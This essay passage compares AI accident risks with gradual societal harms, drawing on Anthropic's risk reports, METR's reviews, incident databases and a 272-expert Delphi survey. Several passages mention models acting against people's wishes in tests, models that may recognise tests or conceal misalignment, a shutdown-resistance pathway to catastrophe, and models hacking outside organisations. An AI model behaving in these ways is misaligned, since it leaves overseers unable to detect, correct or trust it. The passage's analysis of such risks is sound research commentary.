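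The company could respond this quickly because it knew which system was at fault and controlled it. Germany's fines for platforms that left hateful posts online took effect more than two years after the refugees began arriving in large numbers. No one can order a halt if trust declines because of thousands of products from hundreds of companies.

### Whether small accidents point to large ones

No recorded AI accident has come close to causing a global catastrophe. These incidents are evidence of catastrophic risk only if more capable models with similar faults could do far more damage. Anthropic partly accepts this reasoning. In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of the recent incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

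METR reviewed that estimate in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

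This review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing. Its conclusion may also date quickly, because limited capabilities stop being a safeguard as models improve. Just over two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more private data and examined the danger that AI speeds up its own development. It also concluded that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but that they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

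Counting small accidents is a poor way to predict large ones if the two have different causes. Before an explosion killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005, BP had taken its improving record on personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe. But precautions against slipping on stairs don't stop a tower from overfilling with fuel. Likewise, the number of deepfake scams in a database gives almost no information about whether an AI system could escape human control. The test incidents are more relevant because they involve models acting against people's wishes. But they are evidence only for an early step towards catastrophe, not for the later ones, in which a system would have to resist shutdown, spread the damage and prevent recovery.

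Research on AI's effects on society has reached a similar stage. Experiments have shown that chatbots can change opinions and make people less willing to apologise, but nobody has observed these effects grow into a collapse. So although accidents are much better documented than social harms, the gap is smaller for catastrophes. Part of the gap is a real difference in evidence, because testers can replay an accident and change one detail at a time, which is impossible with a decade of falling trust, and part comes from which harms get recorded.

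The records may also miss the most important accidents, because a misaligned system that concealed what it was doing would leave nothing to report. Bengio and colleagues say that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. In the UK institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have become safer or better at recognising a test.

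### Measuring effects on society directly

Researchers who want to detect gradual harm have to measure whole populations instead of waiting for incident reports. Company risk assessments include little such measurement. Anthropic's August report, for example, concentrates on misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, and leaves job losses to the company's other research.

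*Underwriting the Agent Economy* tries to adjust incident counts for the growth of AI use. It combines the AI Incident Database, companies' disclosures, American data on child exploitation, notices sent to online platforms under EU law, and court filings into an index, and finds that incidents have declined relative to use. Insurers need such a rate to set prices, but the total may matter more to society. If use quadruples while incidents double, each use is half as risky, but twice as many people are harmed. The index also misses harm that nobody reports, since none of its sources include it.

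Other approaches don't depend on reports of harm, but each covers only part of the route from AI to a damaged society.

| Approach | What it measures | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning chatbot conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did | How often replies could distort users' beliefs, values or actions | What users believe and do months later |
| Payroll and hiring data | Whether jobs exposed to AI are disappearing | Whether the people affected turn against institutions |
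| Repeated surveys, such as Pew's | Trust in other people | Whether AI changed it |
| Indicators that Kulveit and colleagues and Sahoo have proposed | AI's share of output, corporate decisions and popular culture | Whether people have lost a value or would object to the change |

The scans come closest to an incident record for gradual harm, and they show how much a database can miss. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found, a widely used chatbot would have tens of thousands of severe cases a day, while the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents of every kind in three months. But the severe cases are conversations that might do harm, and most of them may not.

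To connect the rows of the table, researchers would need people's permission to combine their survey answers and job histories with records of their AI use. Companies hold most of the usage records, while universities and statistical agencies run most of the surveys. Even with the combined data, researchers would need a chance difference in timing or geography to isolate AI's effect, such as the one created by hills that blocked radio signals in Rwanda.

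Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench policies that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Governments can start measuring early at little risk. This matters for gradual harm because nobody can go back and ask people how much they trusted each other before they used AI, whereas an investigator can reconstruct an accident from logs. Governments can still collect this baseline in countries where few people use AI.

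## What experts and the public judge most dangerous

Researchers can compare the danger of a misaligned AI system with that of a public that no longer agrees on basic facts by asking people to rate both on one scale, which few surveys had done before 2025. Incident databases count accidents and social surveys track trust, so neither allows this comparison. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, using the categories in Slattery and colleagues' repository.

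### How 272 experts rated the risks

The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway everyone else. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk.

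People rated the severity of a risk only if they said they had expertise in it. They spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, based on how likely they thought each level was by 2030, so 10 points on the top level meant a 10% chance of catastrophe. They did this once for "business as usual", where governments and organisations add no AI-specific protections, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", where they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The instructions didn't specify those efforts, so the experts may have pictured different policies.

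Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table compares some of the societal risks with the two that most resemble accidents. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals where the study published them.

| Risk | Type | Business as usual | With further mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | Societal | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
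| Inequality and unemployment | Societal | More than 10% | 11% |
| False information | Societal | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 7% |
| Dangerous capabilities | Accident-like | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Misalignment | Accident-like | 17% | 9% |

The 17% for misalignment is the figure with mitigation plus the eight points that mitigation removed. The 7% for false information comes from PPC Land, a trade publication, and is less certain than the other figures. Four more risks belong in this comparison: loss of consensus reality (people no longer agreeing on basic facts about the world), disinformation, loss of human agency, and AI systems that aren't capable or robust enough for their tasks. With mitigation, each has a 5% to 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, since all 24 risks stayed at 5% or above and only five exceeded 10%.

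Power centralisation and misalignment are the most direct comparison between a societal risk and an accident risk, and they are practically level. They differ by one percentage point, while the margin of error for power centralisation alone is about six points either way. Dangerous capabilities also lead power centralisation by less than the margin of error. They lead false information by 8.7 points, and this difference is probably real, because a rough calculation from the published intervals gives a margin of about 6.6 points.

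But the experts were rating a mixture of causes under both false information and dangerous capabilities, so the difference between the two ratings isn't really one between accidents and social harm. The study defines false information as something AI systems spread inadvertently, which makes much of it a malfunction with social effects. Dangerous capabilities include deception, weapons design and self-copying, and the harm may come from a terrorist as easily as from a misaligned system.

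The experts expected mitigation to reduce every risk, but by different amounts. They expected it to cut misalignment by nearly half and power centralisation by about two-fifths. One expert called power centralisation perhaps the hardest risk to reduce, because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. Structural risks may not be harder to reduce in general, though. The estimate for another structural risk, competitive dynamics (a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems), fell from 16.6% to 7% with mitigation, one of the largest falls in the study. Saeri and colleagues can't tell whether the larger falls reflect risks that are easier to reduce or only risks that had further to fall.

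These figures are averages, which a few very worried people can raise considerably. Eighty people claimed expertise in power centralisation. If 64 of them had put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the other 16 at 70%, the average would still be 18%. The team doesn't report that exact split, but it does say the experts disagreed most sharply about how likely catastrophe was.

Different people also rated different risks. There were 125 self-described experts on misalignment and 66 on inequality and unemployment, with some overlap. People tend to specialise in what worries them. If misalignment researchers are more pessimistic than labour economists, part of the difference in how the two risks were rated comes from temperament.

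### A million deaths or $100 billion

The study used a common definition of catastrophe to compare 24 very different risks. The top level of its scale begins at more than a million deaths, or $100 billion in financial losses, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", and also covers infrastructure, privacy, the environment and other areas. The experts were to rate each risk by whichever kind of harm reached the highest level, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, so a purely financial loss could count as a catastrophe.

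The scale treats $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths, or $100,000 per life. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which would make a million deaths at least a hundred times worse than the financial loss. The scale therefore gives more weight to risks that do a little economic harm to many people. If 400,000 people worldwide each lost $50,000 a year in wages for five years, the $100 billion total would make unemployment a catastrophe by this definition. One expert reasoned this way, pointing out that 200 graphic designers who each lose a year's work at that salary together lose millions of dollars.

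Taken literally, the scale should have made a catastrophe from unemployment almost certain, but the experts gave it a probability of 11% even with mitigation, so many of them must have had something worse in mind. Others judged by financial losses. An expert on false information, for example, cited the worldwide cost of scams and doubted that any effort could keep the damage below $100 billion in five years. The average for each risk therefore combines answers to different questions.

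The threshold for political harm is much higher. A breakdown of democratic institutions followed by an authoritarian takeover counts only as "severe", one level below catastrophic, while a global collapse of democracy counts as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might belong at the same level as 100 million deaths instead of one million. They also suspect that people can more easily imagine a cyberattack reaching the top level than a gradual social change doing so. The scale therefore makes some societal risks look larger and others smaller, and nobody knows how fairer equivalences would change the ranking.

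The gap between two risks also depends on how the ratings are summarized. False information and dangerous capabilities had nearly the same average severity, 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, but their chances of catastrophe differed by nearly nine percentage points. An average treats each step up the scale as equal. A risk with a 20% chance of level 5 and an 80% chance of level 3 averages 3.4, as does one with a 40% chance of level 4 and a 60% chance of level 3, but only the first could kill more than a million people. Averages are therefore a poor guide for someone who cares mainly about the worst outcomes.

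It is also unclear how much of the harm the experts were supposed to attribute to AI. One of them asked whether to estimate the total harm or only the difference from a world without AI. Another, writing about the loss of consensus reality, included the war in Ukraine, trade wars and deaths from disagreements over COVID-19. AI may worsen such conflicts, but most of the damage would have happened anyway. This problem is smaller for accidents involving AI, because an accident such as an AI agent deleting a database couldn't happen without AI.

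Adding up the percentages also would not show whether societal risks outweigh accidents in total. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns that the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. For example, the definition of power centralisation includes increased inequality, which is also a separate category.

### When everyone chooses three

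The team also asked all the experts which three risks on the full list concerned them most over the same five years. Their answers produced a different ranking from the severity estimates, which the experts had made only for risks in their own subjects.

| Risk | Share of experts choosing it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
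| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Three of these five concerns are about politics or public agreement on facts. Two of those three, disinformation and loss of consensus reality, were not among the five risks with the highest average severity. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth by severity.

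One explanation is that people worry more about vivid risks outside their own field, which they know from the news. The other is that the severity scale misses something about social harm that the experts care about, such as living in a country where people don't believe one another. Saeri and colleagues mention both possibilities, but their data can't distinguish between them.

The votes were widely scattered. Even the most common choice got only about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received if everyone had picked three at random. The gaps among these five are within the margin of error. The list supports the claim that many experts take social risks as seriously as accidents, but not that they rank social risks higher.

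### Earlier surveys and forecasting tournaments

AI researchers were already concerned about social harm in 2023, when Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. More than half thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted about each of six scenarios, including the spread of false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These were separate questions, so the answers show little about whether social harm or extinction-level outcomes worried researchers more.

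Forecasting tournaments produce far lower estimates. For *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger and colleagues brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, to debate the risks. They defined a catastrophe as the death of about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues report that the estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The Delphi figure for misalignment is about fifty times the top of that range.

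Much of the gap must come from the definitions, because the tournament's definition of a catastrophe required 800 times as many deaths and could not be met by financial losses. The choice of people also matters. In the tournament, the specialists' typical estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 3%, compared with about 0.4% for the superforecasters. The Delphi panel consisted of specialists, many of whom had volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues accept that it may be more worried than experts in general.

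The superforecasters have the better record, but it comes mostly from questions about elections, wars and prices that resolve within a year or two. On AI itself they have done badly. They expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about 2035, and the specialists expected it in about 2030. It happened in July 2025. The superforecasters could still be right about how dangerous AI is, but underestimating how fast it improves makes their very low risk estimates less reassuring.

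Saeri and colleagues say that their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose standard, since it would count estimates of 2% and 20% as agreeing. The forecasting question they cite also uses a different threshold, a thousand deaths or $200 billion in losses.

The most recent judgements on misalignment don't include percentages. METR judged that Anthropic's July models probably posed a low risk of catastrophe. This is consistent with the Delphi panel's 17%, because the panel was estimating the risk from every model that anyone will build before late 2030. There is no comparable recent judgement on the risk that AI will destabilise a society, partly because no company has to publish one before it releases a product.

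### What the public fears

Americans are worried about AI, but the polls don't show clearly which danger they have in mind. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), from a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast. Only 8% said it was developing too slowly. People could say AI is developing too fast because they fear for their jobs, their children or the human race.

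In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data. That is a large share for an idea once confined to a few philosophers and engineers. But it is easy to tell a pollster that you are "somewhat concerned", and respondents didn't have to weigh extinction against other worries, so some may be more concerned about everyday problems such as their electricity bills.

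A pollster could find out how the public ranks the dangers only by making people choose among them, as the Delphi team did when it had its experts choose three. Even then, the answers would be better evidence of what people will vote for than of what will harm them. The two are connected for social instability, because widespread fear of disruption could help to cause it, as Jedlička argued, but fear of a misaligned system doesn't make the system any less aligned.

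### What large companies admit to

Companies know better than the public how they use AI. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined what companies say about AI's risks in 539 documents, mainly annual reports, AI policies and similar statements, from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. A language model searched the documents for any acknowledgement of the 24 risks, and people checked its classifications.

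Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk at all, as did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000. The top 100 acknowledged discrimination most often, with 41 companies mentioning it, followed by weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, and loss of privacy. Among the societal risks, 16 companies mentioned false information, 12 disinformation, four loss of human agency, and three inequality and unemployment. None mentioned power centralisation or loss of consensus reality. Companies mentioned accident-like risks little more often, with 18 citing unreliable systems, four dangerous capabilities, and two misalignment.

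The experts' severity ratings did not correlate with the number of companies that acknowledged each risk. Even among the 13 companies in the top 100 that build general-purpose AI models, 11 acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both discuss misalignment at length, were not in the sample because neither was listed on a stock exchange when the team selected the companies.

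Companies write annual reports for investors, so they mention risks that could cost them money. A biased hiring tool brings lawsuits, and a cyberattack stops production. A decline in public agreement about facts costs any single company almost nothing, and a technology company that warned about technology companies having too much power would be helping its regulators. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that they think these risks are small, but it does suggest that they will neglect them. Companies have a financial reason to prevent the accidents they would have to pay for, but not to prevent the most extreme accidents, which would mostly harm other people, or most of the social harm.

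### What expert agreement is worth

Two hundred and seventy-two experts sound like a lot of evidence. They would be if each had observed something different, but people who study AI risk read many of the same papers, follow the same news and talk to each other. When they are wrong, they are likely to be wrong in the same direction. If *n* people make errors of similar size that have an average correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as accurate as that of

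*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent people. For 80 experts and a correlation of 0.2, that is fewer than five. Adding more experts barely helps, because the number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is also five. The confidence intervals in the Delphi study reflect how much the answers varied among the experts, so they can't reveal an error that the experts share.

The Delphi method may strengthen such errors by showing everyone the group's answers, but it can also correct misunderstandings. Some of the experts changed their ratings after reading an argument they hadn't considered. The team reported "consensus" only on who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. The experts remained divided on severity, particularly for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no history from which to estimate a base rate. These three risks matter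 most for comparing accidents with social harm.

The panel also gave its ratings before some relevant events. One participant wrote in 2025 that AI tools weren't yet advanced enough to create their own goals. The 2026 incidents in which models hacked outside organisations are relevant to that view, even if the models were pursuing a task someone had given them. The eight-week experiment on hidden persuasion, which found little effect, also came later. A panel that met today might rate misalignment higher and disinformation lower, though the AI-made advertising in the American midterms could push the disinformation rating back up.

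Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, quotes Peter Slattery, a member of the team, describing the risks as things that experts think are "worth paying attention to now". The study supports that modest reading, and it gives no sign that specialists as a group regard social harm as secondary. But the experts assessed likelihood and severity by 2030, which covers only two of the four premises behind the argument for equal concern. They did not estimate whether the harm would last, and they were not asked which measures would reduce it or at what cost.

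Events up to late 2030 will partly test the experts' estimates. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one until then would be about 15%. The true chance is higher because the risks overlap, so five years without a catastrophe would be only mild evidence that the experts were too pessimistic. Their estimates for the middle levels of the scale are easier to check, because such harms should be more frequent. An outage that closes the hospitals in several towns is easy to recognise, and investigators can usually find out whether an AI system caused it. Forecasts for power centralisation are harder to score, because people would first have to agree on how much power had shifted and how much of the shift was due to AI.
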